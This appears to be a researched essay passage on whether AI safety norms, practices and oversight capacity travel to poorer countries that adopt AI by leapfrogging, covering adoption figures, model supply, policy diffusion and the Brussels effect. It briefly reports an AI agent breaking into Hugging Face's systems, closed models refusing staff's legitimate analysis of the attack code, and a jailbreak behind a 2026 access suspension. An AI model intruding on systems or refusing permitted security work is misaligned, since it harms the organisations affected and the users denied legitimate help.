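# How AI safety norms reach countries that adopt AI by leapfrogging

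## What is leapfrogging, and what would it mean for safety to come with it?

Leapfrogging means adopting a newer technology without first adopting the older one, or without building the infrastructure that the older one needed. The usual example is the mobile phone, which many countries in Africa and Asia adopted without first running landlines to most homes. Politicians and development agencies now use the term for artificial intelligence (AI). They hope that a country with few data centres, few AI engineers and hardly any software industry can go straight to using AI systems made by foreign companies.

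Countries that adopted a technology early usually built up ways of keeping it safe, such as tests, inspections and complaint procedures, often slowly and after things had gone wrong. A country that skips the early stage may get the technology without these safety practices, or it may get both together. The economic theory of leapfrogging explains why countries skip stages and helps identify what they can do without, but it is about productivity, so it doesn't settle whether safety practices will come with the technology.

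### The telephone and its limits

Ghana had about one fixed telephone line per 100 people in both 2000 and 2017, while its mobile subscriptions rose from 0.7 per 100 people to 127.5. UNCTAD's *Leapfrogging*, a 2018 policy brief from the United Nations trade and development body, gives similar figures for Mali, Nepal, Cambodia and Côte d'Ivoire. These countries lost little by skipping landlines. Fixed lines worldwide peaked at 19 per 100 people in 2006, according to ITU's *5G subscriptions already represent more than one-third of all mobile broadband subscriptions* (2025), a statistical summary from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies.

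Subscription counts overstate how many people have phones, because many people hold more than one subscription. ITU (2026) puts phone ownership in low-income countries at 57 per cent of people aged ten and over, and internet use at 32 per cent. So a country can leapfrog while a large part of its population has no phone.

The mobile phone may also be a poor guide to other technologies. NextBillion's *The Limits of Leapfrogging* (2008), which reprints an article from *The Economist*, calls it "rather unusual" in this respect. The article's reason, quoted on the blog The Technium, is that the latest technologies spread widely only where a solid layer of intermediate technology already exists.

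Ajay Banga, the president of the World Bank, has a similar doubt about AI. In GovInsider's *Everyone is betting on leapfrogging AI*, Mohamed Shareef, a former minister in the Maldives, recounts that someone asked Banga whether developing countries could leapfrog into AI as Africa had leapfrogged into mobile money (payment accounts that run on a phone, such as Kenya's M-Pesa). Banga said he wasn't certain, and pointed to how much computing power and electricity AI needs. That objection applies most to countries that want to train large models or run them on their own soil. A clinic that sends its questions to a server abroad needs a phone, a signal and a way to pay the bill, so for that kind of use the comparison with mobile phones holds up better than Banga's answer suggests.

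### Why a latecomer can skip a stage

*Economics of technological leapfrogging* (Lee, 2019) summarises a 1988 argument by the economists Carlota Perez and Luc Soete. When a technology is young, no firm dominates it and the specialised machines that will later make mass production cheap don't exist yet, so a newcomer can enter. Established countries have already sunk money into the previous technology, which gives them a reason to keep using it.

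Experience, like money, can hold a leader back. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) models this with two countries, called Britain and America. Workers get better at making a product by making it, and what they learn stays in their own country. Britain starts with a long lead in manufacturing and therefore pays higher wages. Then a new technique appears that is better than the old one for anyone equally practiced in both. Because nobody has practiced it yet, it looks worse to British firms than the technique they already use. In America, where wages are lower and workers have little skill in the old technique, the new one can be profitable immediately.

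The condition fits on one line. Let μ be the share of world spending that goes to manufactured goods, which the model puts above one half. While Britain makes all the manufactures and America grows food, British wages are μ/(1 − μ) times American wages. The new technique is profitable in America if

A₂(0) / A₁(K) > (1 − μ) / μ

where A₂(0) is output per worker with the new technique and no experience, and A₁(K) is British output per worker with the old technique after experience K. Suppose μ is 0.6. British wages are then one and a half times American ones, and the new technique pays in America as long as it is more than two-thirds as productive as the old one is in Britain. British firms stay with what they know, which is sensible for each of them. America gains practice, and if the new technique has enough room to improve, America overtakes.

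Brezis and her colleagues say that leapfrogging happens only if wages differ a lot between countries, the new technique looks poor to experienced producers but is much better in the end, and experience with the old technology is of little use with the new one. The last condition matters most for safety, and it is an assumption of their model.

The model also differs from current AI adoption in that Britain and America compete to make things, whereas most countries that leapfrog into AI will use systems that others make. UNCTAD distinguishes making a technology from adopting it and finds that poorer countries mainly leapfrog by adopting, so the wage mechanism largely does not apply to them. They still have the advantage of less to write off, as when a ministry has no old computer system to replace.

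Even users need abilities of their own. Steinmueller (2001), in *ICTs and the possibilities for leapfrogging by developing countries*, listed four prerequisites for leapfrogging in information technology:

- absorptive capacity, meaning the skill to learn a technology and adapt it to local conditions;
- access to the equipment and the know-how;
- complementary technologies, which may be as basic as a steady electricity supply;
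- links to the markets where the resulting products and services will sell.

He thought the market links were the hardest to achieve, and that no strategy could avoid the need for absorptive capacity. He noted that few technologies work just because someone installs them and switches them on. For organisations that only use computers, he judged that "virtually all the problems are organizational."

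### What a country skips along with the cables

Some old knowledge is disposable. Steinmueller gives the example of punched cards. Before 1970 every programmer had to learn to prepare them, but people can now learn to program without using them. Likewise, a country that never had landlines doesn't need people who can repair them.

But a telephone network also leaves a country with people and records that aren't part of the network. Engineers learn which faults are dangerous, inspectors learn what to look for, courts work out who pays when a customer is harmed, and somebody keeps the accident records. With AI, the earlier stage is several decades of ordinary computing, which produced hospital software departments, data protection offices, and judges who have already heard a case about a faulty program. Some of that experience is specific to old software and can be discarded. Other parts are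 habits, like asking who changed the system last week or keeping the previous version so that staff can go back to it, and these are as useful with an AI model as they were with a payroll program. The Brezis model's condition that old experience is of little use with the new technology therefore seems a much less safe assumption for oversight than for production skills.

A country can also skip public objection. Steinmueller's paper has an early case from Malaysia, which was preparing a smart card for government services around 2000. He cites two researchers, Zaharom Nain and Mustafa Anuar, who noted that rich countries would find it very hard to put a passport, a driving licence and health information on a single card, because of worries about confidentiality and government control. In a discussion of leapfrogging this reads as an opportunity for Malaysia, but public objection is also a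 safeguard, and it was weaker there.

Shareef is hopeful, arguing that the leapfrog really available to poorer states is in governance. A state with no AI industry to protect, no powerful local platforms and no old rules to undo can write coherent rules from scratch. He is probably right about that, but enforcing the rules is harder because the regulator has no local AI industry from which to hire engineers.

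In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, a study of how African governments talk about AI, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) find the case for leaving safety until later incomplete. A government short of nurses and electricity might reasonably treat AI safety as a luxury until it is richer, but they answer that disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are already present, and that dependence on foreign systems is building up now. They add that the supposed trade-off between safety and opportunity is partly a product of politics, including the influence of large technology firms over government priorities. The first answer is stronger, because safety is not a luxury if going without it already does damage.

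### How an imported model arrives

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer has adjusted during long training on text and other data. This training is the step that takes enormous computing power. A trained model can reach a user in another country in two main ways. To see the difference, suppose a small rural clinic wants a chatbot to answer patients' text messages about symptoms and medicines in the local language, and its manager pays a programmer to set it up.

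The programmer might choose a hosted model, one that runs on its provider's servers. Each patient's message then travels over the internet to those servers, perhaps on another continent. Because the provider controls the model, it can improve it overnight, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. The clinic can do none of this, and the chatbot's behavior may change without warning.

Or the programmer might choose an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, change and run. The chatbot can then sit on a computer in the clinic's back office. It keeps working when the connection fails, and patients' messages need not leave the building. On the other hand, the company that made the model can't see what this copy is doing, can't correct it and can't take it back. (There are mixtures. Some companies host open-weight models that others made, so a clinic may use one over the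 internet much as it would a hosted model.)

The provider is the organisation that makes or hosts the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, in this case the clinic. This distinction determines whom a patient can complain to. Patients see the clinic's name on the messages and may never learn that a provider exists.

The chatbot will probably be clumsy in the local language at first. To improve it, the programmer could fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand real exchanges between nurses and patients. This costs far less than training a model from scratch, but it adjusts the same numbers that store everything else the model has learned, so it can unintentionally change other behaviour. The provider's tests of the original model therefore no longer fully describe the version that patients are using.

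### Norms, practices and the capacity to oversee

A safety norm is a shared expectation about how people should test, limit, monitor or correct AI, whether or not it is law. One example is that a health chatbot should send anyone with chest pain to a nurse. A safety practice is what people do to meet the norm. In this case, a programmer might send the chatbot fifty made-up messages about chest pain each month and record the replies. A ministry can announce the norm in an afternoon, but someone has to spend time on the practice every month for as long as the chatbot runs.

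Oversight capacity is the state's ability to know which AI systems are in use, test them, stop them, and get harm put right.

The health ministry can't easily know that the clinic is using a chatbot. The manager paid for the service by card, or the programmer downloaded a file, so nothing came through customs and the ministry has no reason to have heard of it. To find out, it would need a register, a condition on clinic funding, or inspectors who ask. It would also need to know which version the clinic is running, since last month's model and this month's may give different answers about the same fever.

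To test the chatbot, the ministry needs people who speak the language, clinicians who know the national treatment guidelines, and questions that cover the dangerous cases, such as the right dose of a medicine for an infant of a given weight. The provider's own results are of little use for this if they are mostly in English. Someone has to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

How the ministry can stop the chatbot depends a good deal on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. In either case, it can order the clinic to switch the chatbot off, provided it has the legal power and someone to check that the clinic complies. If the model is hosted, the ministry can also ask the provider to cut off every clinic in the country at once, though a foreign company may not feel obliged to respond. If the model is open-weight, no provider can cut off all the copies, so officials have to reach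 each one separately.

Suppose the chatbot tells a mother to give her child too much of a medicine, and the child falls ill. To put the harm right, she needs somewhere to complain, the clinic needs to have kept the messages, and a court or official must be able to decide whether the clinic, the programmer or a provider with no office in the country should pay. The other clinics using the same model also need to hear about the mistake.

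The four abilities depend on one another, though not in a fixed order. A ministry can't test a chatbot it doesn't know about, but it can ban one without testing it, at the risk of banning a good one. Officials often learn that a system exists through a working complaints desk, so that is a sensible place for a poor ministry to begin.

### Three possible outcomes

In the best case of leapfrogging, safety practices arrive with the tool. The provider has tested the model in the patients' language, or the clinic's contract requires monthly checks and reports of serious errors and clinic staff carry them out. This could happen without a national AI law.

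Rules could also arrive without the capacity to enforce them. Parliament might require a risk assessment for every medical AI system when the ministry has nobody to read the assessments, so the clinic never files one. Iluobe and Selvan suspect that in much of Africa, where national AI strategies mention safety, the language probably exceeds the institutions' ability to carry it out. Their own evidence is what governments say in speeches and strategy documents, so they rely on other researchers for the state of the institutions. The essay in Africa Is Country's *The stories shaping Africa’s AI future* (2026) gives a reason to expect the same gap, which is that a state can declare its authority over AI but have little material control if it depends on foreign cloud services, imported models and outside consultants.

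Or the tool arrives alone, with no rules and no practice, and the patients do the testing.

A single country can have all three outcomes at once, with careful checks at a teaching hospital in the capital and none at a district clinic. Countries can also move between outcomes, as when regulators catch up with a technology some years after it has spread. Telling the outcomes apart takes evidence of what people did, because a strategy document is compatible with any of them. Better evidence would be a dated test in a local language, a system that an official switched off, or a complaint that got an answer. A lack of reported accidents is almost no evidence of safety, because even a dangerous chatbot produces no reports in a clinic where nobody writes anything down.

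## Are poorer countries really leapfrogging into AI, and with whose models?

People in poorer countries are taking up AI, but they aren't catching up with people in richer ones. In the second quarter of 2026, 16.2 per cent of working-age people in the Global South (loosely, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) used generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request. In the Global North, 28.8 per cent did. Both figures are Microsoft estimates reported in a Chinese news item, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The earlier figures below are from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

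| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The divide is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but use grew by about a quarter in both groups, so the ratio between them hardly changed. The AI figures so far show nothing like the spread of mobile phones in Ghana, although a year is a short time to judge by.

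The averages cover very different countries. South Africa reached 23.1 per cent in the first quarter, ranking 46th of 147 economies, according to IT-Online, a South African news site. In the second quarter, Thailand was at 13.4 per cent and the United Arab Emirates at 73.3 per cent, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026).

Twelve of the fifteen economies where the share of people using AI rose most between the first half of 2025 and early 2026 are in Asia. They include rich countries like South Korea and Japan, but also poorer ones like Laos, Cambodia, Vietnam and Uzbekistan. El Salvador, up 25.7 per cent, is the only Latin American country on the list. These increases are relative to starting points that were often low. Thailand's share rose by 36 per cent and is still below the average for the Global South.

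### Why the adoption figures differ

Microsoft counts anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, so someone who tried a chatbot once counts the same as someone who uses one all day. It starts from telemetry, the usage records that software sends back to its maker, and adjusts for each country's mix of devices and share of people online. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The estimates presumably depend more on the adjustment in much of Africa and South Asia, where most people go online by phone and few own a Windows computer.

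Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) also warns that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Russia and Iran are among the fifteen fastest growers, so their places on that list are less reliable than most.

Surveys can give much higher numbers than Microsoft's. One widely quoted figure for Kenya is 42.1 per cent, but that is a share of internet users, while Microsoft's figure is a share of all working-age people. In a country where 32 per cent of people are online, the average for low-income countries, 42.1 per cent of internet users would be about 13 per cent of the population. Online surveys also tend to reach young and well-connected people, who are more likely to have tried a chatbot.

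The International AI Safety Report 2026, which experts from many countries wrote for governments, puts AI use across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America at probably below 10 per cent. The average could still be 16 per cent if a few large or better-off countries pull it up.

All these numbers count people who knowingly use an AI product. A patient who texts a clinic and gets an answer from its chatbot probably appears in none of them. This is a serious gap for the safety of deployed systems, because the patient never chose the product and can't easily judge it.

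### Electricity, connections and skills

Microsoft blames the divide on gaps in electricity, internet use and digital skills. In the Global North, 98.1 per cent of people have electricity, 90.1 per cent use the internet and 70.1 per cent have basic digital skills. In the Global South, the shares are 88.9, 65.7 and 48.2 per cent.

Among people who are online, about 31 in 100 used AI in the North in the first quarter of 2026, against about 23 in 100 in the South. That makes the North's rate about 1.3 times the South's, compared with nearly 1.8 times across the whole population. The comparison is rough because the internet figures cover all ages, and the gap narrows partly because Microsoft uses internet access to estimate AI use. Still, it suggests that people in poorer countries who have a connection take up AI almost as readily as people elsewhere. A third of people in the South have no connection,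 and AI does not help them get one.

Microsoft's earlier *AI Diffusion Report* estimated that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. It also found that, even after allowing for income and internet access, AI use is lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text to train on. Use has risen where models have improved in a language. Microsoft links a jump in use in South Korea to the release of GPT-5, an OpenAI model that was much better in Korean than its predecessors. Microsoft's benchmark for showing progress outside English covers fourteen languages, including Swahili and Yoruba but not Lao or Malawi's Chichewa.

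The sceptics therefore have a good case. World Bank president Ajay Banga's doubt about leapfrogging into AI fits with the Bank's annual study. *World Development Report 2026* says AI's demands for computing, data and skills could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Countries that want to build their own systems also face political obstacles. According to GovInsider, Kazakhstan tried to build a supercomputer and had to wait for an American licence to buy chips from Nvidia, the dominant maker. GovInsider also reports that Malaysia announced national AI infrastructure with chips from China's Huawei, then withdrew the statement under pressure.

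Poorer countries are not overtaking richer ones in AI, or even drawing level. But people there who have an internet connection are probably leapfrogging in a narrower sense, using a new technology without first adopting what came before it. A Cambodian shopkeeper, for example, can ask a chatbot to write an advertisement without having bought office software. Microsoft's figures don't show how common this is, because they count AI users without recording which earlier technologies those users skipped.

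### Who supplies the models

American and Chinese companies supply most of the models, but they tend to do so differently. The best-known American models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are hosted, and customers pay to send them requests. Leading Chinese companies more often publish their models' weights, as Alibaba (which makes Qwen), DeepSeek and Moonshot (which makes Kimi) do. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Munga (2026) argues that developers in Africa and other poorer regions are moving from the American hosted models to the Chinese open-weight ones.

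Much of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, the main website where developers share AI models. In its summer 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's open models. A derivative is a model made from an existing one, for example by fine-tuning it or compressing it to fit a smaller computer. Developers were adding about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. By the start of December the Qwen total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey.

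Chinese models also account for 41 per cent of downloads from the site, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. It also reports that in mid-2026 the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many competing models, were all Chinese, and that Claude Opus 4.7 came seventh. This ranking is based on actual requests, and it shows that many people use Chinese models over the internet without downloading them. But developers who use OpenRouter are those who compare models, and the ranking leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

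Derivative counts are a weaker measure of use than their size suggests. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the summer report, 28,531 Qwen derivatives, nearly a fifth of the total, are only conversions to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Across Hugging Face, 85.6 per cent of models have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, and 1.5 per cent of models account for 99.2 per cent of downloads.

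Download counts are also misleading because software fetches files automatically and repeatedly. One small model from before the chatbot era, which turns sentences into numbers so that a computer can search them, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months.

The figures also depend on who is counting. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months and had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's number at the time. Alibaba may be including other download sites. Hugging Face's counts also leave out requests to hosted models and any model that, for example, a hospital fine-tunes and keeps on its own computers.

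The largest problem with using these figures for poorer countries is that they are world totals. Munga notes that some developers in Silicon Valley use Chinese models too, so a rising Qwen count could come from California as easily as from Nairobi or Bogotá. The totals are consistent with the claim that poorer countries in particular are choosing Chinese models, but the evidence for it comes from accounts by developers and reporters there. The claim is plausible, though it concerns people who build AI products, who are far fewer than the people in Microsoft's figures. A country's students might mostly use ChatGPT while its start-ups build on Qwen.

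### Why developers choose the models they do

The most obvious reason is price. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 lists at $4.40 per million output tokens (pieces of words), while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 lists at $50. Hugging Face found that leading open models match the scores of the best closed ones two to five months later, at about a tenth of the cost in some uses.

This comparison somewhat overstates the price advantage of open models. If the rural clinic's chatbot sends 10,000 replies a month of about 200 tokens each, those two million tokens would cost $8.80 on GLM-5.2 and $100 on Fable 5. They would cost $10 on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller hosted model from Anthropic priced at $5 per million tokens. Price is therefore a strong reason to avoid the most capable hosted models, but a weak reason to avoid hosted models in general. This conclusion does not apply to a product with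 a million users or one that needs the hardest reasoning.

Size and language also matter. A model small enough to run on a phone works without a signal and costs nothing per message. Munga reports that the developer of Uganda's Sunflower model, which runs on Qwen, turned to Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller models need less computing power, fit on phones and can learn speech as well as text, which is useful where many people can't read. Munga takes this as a sign that such developers aren't choosing China, and would use a suitable American product if they could get one. One developer's choice can't prove that, but the practical reasons for it would apply equally in rural Peru.

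Control also matters. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that technology companies don't want to hand their core abilities to a black box that somebody else runs. He has an interest in saying so, but his own staff ran into the problem. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, staff tried to study the captured attack code with leading closed models, which refused because of their safety limits. The staff instead used a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Providers set limits for all their customers, so those limits sometimes block legitimate users.

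### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, developers outside the United States got a stronger reason to want control over the models they use. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff. The order came without notice or an end date, and the government lifted it on 1 July.

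Yasmine Abdillahi, writing for the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, is careful not to overstate the damage. Fable 5 had been public for barely a week and only a few partners could use Mythos 5, so few institutions anywhere depended on them. African governments weren't the target either. But she was alarmed that those governments learned about it from the news the following Monday and had nobody to appeal to.

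The order was about safety. According to Anthropic, the government believed it had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safety controls, but Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The order relied on the provider's power to cut off customers at once, which can also make a hosted model safer than an open-weight one. A health ministry in Africa or Latin America might reasonably want a dangerous model withdrawn, but it had no part in deciding whether this model was dangerous or when its clinics could have it back.

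Putting the provider's servers inside the country wouldn't solve this because, as Abdillahi points out, American export law generally follows the company and the technology, wherever the servers are. She also recalls the 1990s, when the US treated strong encryption as a weapon and some American companies sold deliberately weakened security products abroad. She fears AI will go the same way, with the full version available at home and a weaker one exported.

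She thinks that turning to Chinese suppliers only swaps one dependence for another. That seems right for Chinese hosted services and for future versions of Chinese models. It's less right for weights already on a disk in Lagos, because no government can switch them off from abroad, though the weights keep whatever content controls the maker trained into them.

### What Washington and Beijing offer

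The United States encourages AI exports but keeps the power to stop them. The Biden administration wrote a rule in 2025 that would have sorted countries into tiers and limited where companies could deploy the most advanced models, but the government rescinded it before it took effect. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead calls for exporting the full American "stack" of chips, cloud services, models and applications to partner countries.

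An executive order from the same month describes what such a package should contain, including measures for the security of the models. These measures are mainly meant to keep out hackers, which buyers need, but that is different from checking whether a chatbot gives the right dose of a medicine in Quechua. The Action Plan also tells federal agencies to evaluate advanced models for risks to US national security. Other countries may benefit from those tests but aren't entitled to them.

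China combines cheap technology with diplomacy about AI rules. Chinese firms already supply parts of the AI systems in several African countries, often for less than Western competitors charge. The government's Global AI Governance Initiative appeals directly to poorer countries, and in June 2026 it followed this with a white paper on cooperation in AI governance. But Abdillahi also points to the models' content controls, which follow the Chinese state's interests, and to past allegations of hidden access in Chinese-built infrastructure.

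On paper, the Chinese offer is closer to help with safety, because it at least includes cooperation on governance. But the diplomats who offer cooperation are separate from the companies that release the models, and a developer who downloads Qwen deals with neither. Alibaba releases many Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use and change them, even for profit, and provides them "as is", with no warranty. A developer in Kampala or La Paz who puts one into a clinic has no contract requiring Alibaba to test the resulting system or tell them about faults.

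## By what routes do safety norms cross borders?

A clinic in Kampala might check the chatbot a developer built for it, even though no contract requires the model's maker to do so. Uganda's government might have adopted a foreign rule, the developer might have read about an accident in another country, or the model might already have been trained to be somewhat cautious. Each route depends on a different party to bring in the norm, and this affects whether anyone follows it afterwards.

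### Four ways a policy spreads, and a fifth for products

A policy diffuses when governments' decisions depend systematically on what other governments have already chosen. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a collection on the spread of free markets and democracy, set this against the simpler possibility that each government decides alone. Ten countries might pass AI laws in the same year because each had a scandal of its own, and then nothing has diffused. Where something has, they distinguish four mechanisms:

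- Coercion: a powerful country, or an organisation it influences, changes the costs and benefits until a weaker government adopts the policy. A lender might pay for a new tax computer only if parliament passes an AI risk law.
- Competition: governments match each other's policies to win investment and export customers. A government might drop a planned licence for AI companies after a neighbour without one attracts a data centre.
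- Learning: officials change their minds because of what happened elsewhere. A health ministry might require a test on children's doses after reading that a chatbot abroad got them wrong.
- Emulation: governments adopt what respected countries or experts treat as proper, without being able to tell whether it works. A cabinet might publish AI ethics principles because its neighbours have.

Each mechanism should leave different traces. To show coercion, a researcher must identify the powerful party, show that it wanted the policy, and find the channel, such as loans that the adopting countries especially depended on. Competition should appear among countries that sell similar goods or seek the same investors. If governments are learning, adoption should follow evidence that the policy works. A researcher can infer emulation when a shared language or membership in the same professional networks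 predicts adoption and the other mechanisms don't explain it.

The case that AI norms spread through learning is still weak, because few countries have had AI rules long enough for anyone to measure the results. Governments have adopted AI strategies anyway, and more than half of those newly adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, according to *Policy and Governance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index. That looks more like emulation, or pressure from lenders, than like learning from success. *AI's shadow global governance*, a commentary in Arab News, is more optimistic and describes governments as learning from one another. It places the World Bank at the centre of the developing-country clusters and Spain's thinking close to that of Latin American governments. But the World Bank also lends money, and Spain shares a language with most of Latin America, so coercion or emulation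 could produce the same clusters.

Even when governments do learn from one another, they can learn selectively. Simmons and colleagues describe a study of rich countries that cut public employment in the 1980s and 1990s. Those governments acted on evidence that cuts had helped an economy and heavily discounted evidence that a larger public sector was good for growth. A government that has already decided that regulation kills start-ups will probably weigh other countries' experience with AI laws just as selectively.

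One mechanism can also replace another over time. In *An Integrated Model of Legal Transplantation*, Morin and Gold (2014) asked why developing countries adopt intellectual property rules that go against their own interests. They argue that coercion tends to start the process and then fades, and that other mechanisms, including socialisation, largely replace it. An AI law adopted because a lender insisted on it would therefore need other support once the lender has paid out.

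Products can also carry norms by a fifth route, in which the importing government decides nothing because the maker builds the norm into the product. A chatbot that won't explain how to make a nerve agent in London won't do so in Lusaka either, regardless of Zambian law on AI. The US government expects this route to work in its favour. Its AI Action Plan, as CW Pakistan quotes it, begins: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards."

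In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) write that the United States also shapes practice abroad through cloud services, export controls on chips and standards for safety assessment. They write that China does so through its open-source models and the Digital Silk Road, its programme for building digital infrastructure in other countries.

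### The Brussels effect

One government's rules can shape products sold in countries that never adopted them. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect. Suppose the European Union (EU) requires every medical chatbot to pass a test on dangerous symptoms. An American company that wants to sell to European hospitals makes a chatbot that passes. If it doesn't keep a second, laxer version for other markets, a clinic in Bolivia gets the European version, although Bolivia has passed no such law.

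Bradford calls this the de facto effect. The de jure effect is that other governments write EU-style rules into their own law. Local companies that already comply sometimes lobby for these laws, presumably so that their competitors bear the same costs. EU rules are also easy to copy because they are precise and exist in several languages. Bradford says that a country with less-skilled agencies and courts can in effect outsource its rule-writing to a better-resourced one.

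Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview, gives five conditions for a jurisdiction to regulate the world in this way:

- it has a consumer market so large that global companies can't afford to leave;
- it has regulators able to turn that market into influence;
- it has the political will to set strict rules;
- the thing it regulates can't move away, as consumers can't and capital can;
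- companies can't easily divide their production between markets, or don't want to.

In her view, only the EU currently meets all five conditions, and the last, that companies don't divide their products or practices between markets, matters most. Dividing them may be legally impossible, as with a global merger, which companies can't complete in one country and abandon in another. It may be technically difficult, as it often is with data privacy. Two versions may cost more than one. A company may also not want some customers to find out that it protects them less than Europeans.

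The cost reason comes down to a comparison. Let F be the yearly cost of keeping a second, laxer version, c the extra yearly cost per user of the strict version, and N the number of users outside the EU. If only cost matters, the company gives everyone the strict version when

F > cN

Suppose, using invented figures, that a second version costs $2 million a year and the strict standard adds 10 cents per user. A company with 10 million users outside Europe saves money by applying European rules everywhere, since that costs only $1 million. With 50 million users there, it would cost $5 million, so keeping two versions would be cheaper. The incentive to apply European rules everywhere can therefore weaken as a product gains users outside Europe.

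In AI, F varies widely between safety measures. Training a large model twice is expensive, so changes a company makes in training to comply with EU rules will probably reach users in Bolivia too. Adding a warning notice or a complaints desk for one region is cheap, so the company can limit those to Europe. A European patient's right to complain to a European regulator does not extend to patients elsewhere.

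*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, tentatively predicted that parts of the law would have both de facto and de jure effects abroad. It considered the de facto effect particularly likely for large American technology companies with systems the Act terms "high-risk", the category with heavier duties. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* warns that lawmakers could lose this influence by taking it for granted and regulating badly.

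A small importing country meets few of the conditions. Suppose Malawi required a provider to test its chatbot in Chichewa, that the test cost $500,000, and that the provider earned $5 a year from each of 20,000 Malawian users. The provider would earn $100,000 a year by staying, so it would probably leave, or ignore the rule and keep serving Malawians over the internet. Although Malawi's consumers can't move away, the provider can do without them. Malawi also lacks the regulators to detect that a provider is breaking the rule.

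A small country still benefits when it wants the same protection as a large market and the company can't cheaply limit the measure to that market. It gets the improvement without writing or enforcing a rule itself. If French regulators require a chatbot to recognise chest pain described in French, a French-speaking patient in Dakar is safer too. A patient who writes in Wolof may not be, and Senegal has no vote if the EU later relaxes the rule.

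### Copying the form

A government that wants more than it gets without acting can copy the foreign rule into its own law, which takes little effort. The risk is isomorphic mimicry, which means copying the form of a well-functioning institution without its function. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) argues that this mimicry helps weak states keep failing. An organisation needs legitimacy, which it can earn by getting results or by pointing to methods that experts abroad call best practice. The second way is easier, and donors encourage it because they can count new laws or training sessions at the end of the year more easily than they can measure better services.

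After violent conflict in the Solomon Islands in the early 2000s, an international mission spent millions of dollars on a modern courthouse and jail. Officials used the courthouse twice in its first year, the jail held a handful of inmates, and a backlog of 800 cases kept growing because magistrates seldom visited. Mozambique, a less extreme case, revised its budget laws and installed an advanced computer system. It outscored every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on a framework that donors use, but it averaged a B for its laws and procedures and a C for what officials did with them. Ministry officials said nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

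Pritchett and colleagues call the companion problem premature load bearing. A young organisation is given tasks it cannot yet handle, so it fails and loses the support it needed to grow. An example would be an AI regulator with six staff and a legal duty to review every high-risk system in its first year.

They also estimate how slowly states gain the ability to carry out policy. They used three measures of government performance in 2008 to calculate each country's average progress since independence, and then how long it would take to reach Singapore's level at that pace. For the fifteen weakest countries, the average was 672 years. This is not a forecast, because a straight-line projection leaves out the possibility of a successful reform. But it is a good reason not to write an AI law that depends on a strong regulator appearing within five years.

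They don't object to all copying. Some problems have a technical solution that works everywhere, such as a cheap vaccine, and these solutions should spread as fast as possible. Courts and schools are different because they depend on very many separate encounters in which someone has to use judgement. AI oversight has parts of both kinds. A ministry can copy a list of test questions about infant doses, translate it and use it next week, but getting inspectors to visit clinics and act on what they find is much more like running a court.

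### The transplant effect

The case studies can't show how common the problem is. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, looked for it statistically in 49 countries. Ten of these, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, had developed their legal systems largely at home. The other 39, the transplants, had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth or early twentieth century. Berkowitz and colleagues called a transplant receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. They judged 28 of the 39 unreceptive.

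To measure how well the law worked, they took five survey scores for 1980 to 1995, each from zero to ten, and combined them into an index they call legality:

Legality = 0.381 × efficiency of the judiciary + 0.578 × rule of law + 0.503 × absence of corruption + 0.347 × low risk of expropriation + 0.384 × low risk of contract repudiation

The weights come from a statistical method that makes one number capture as much of the variation in the five scores as possible, and that number captured about 85 per cent.

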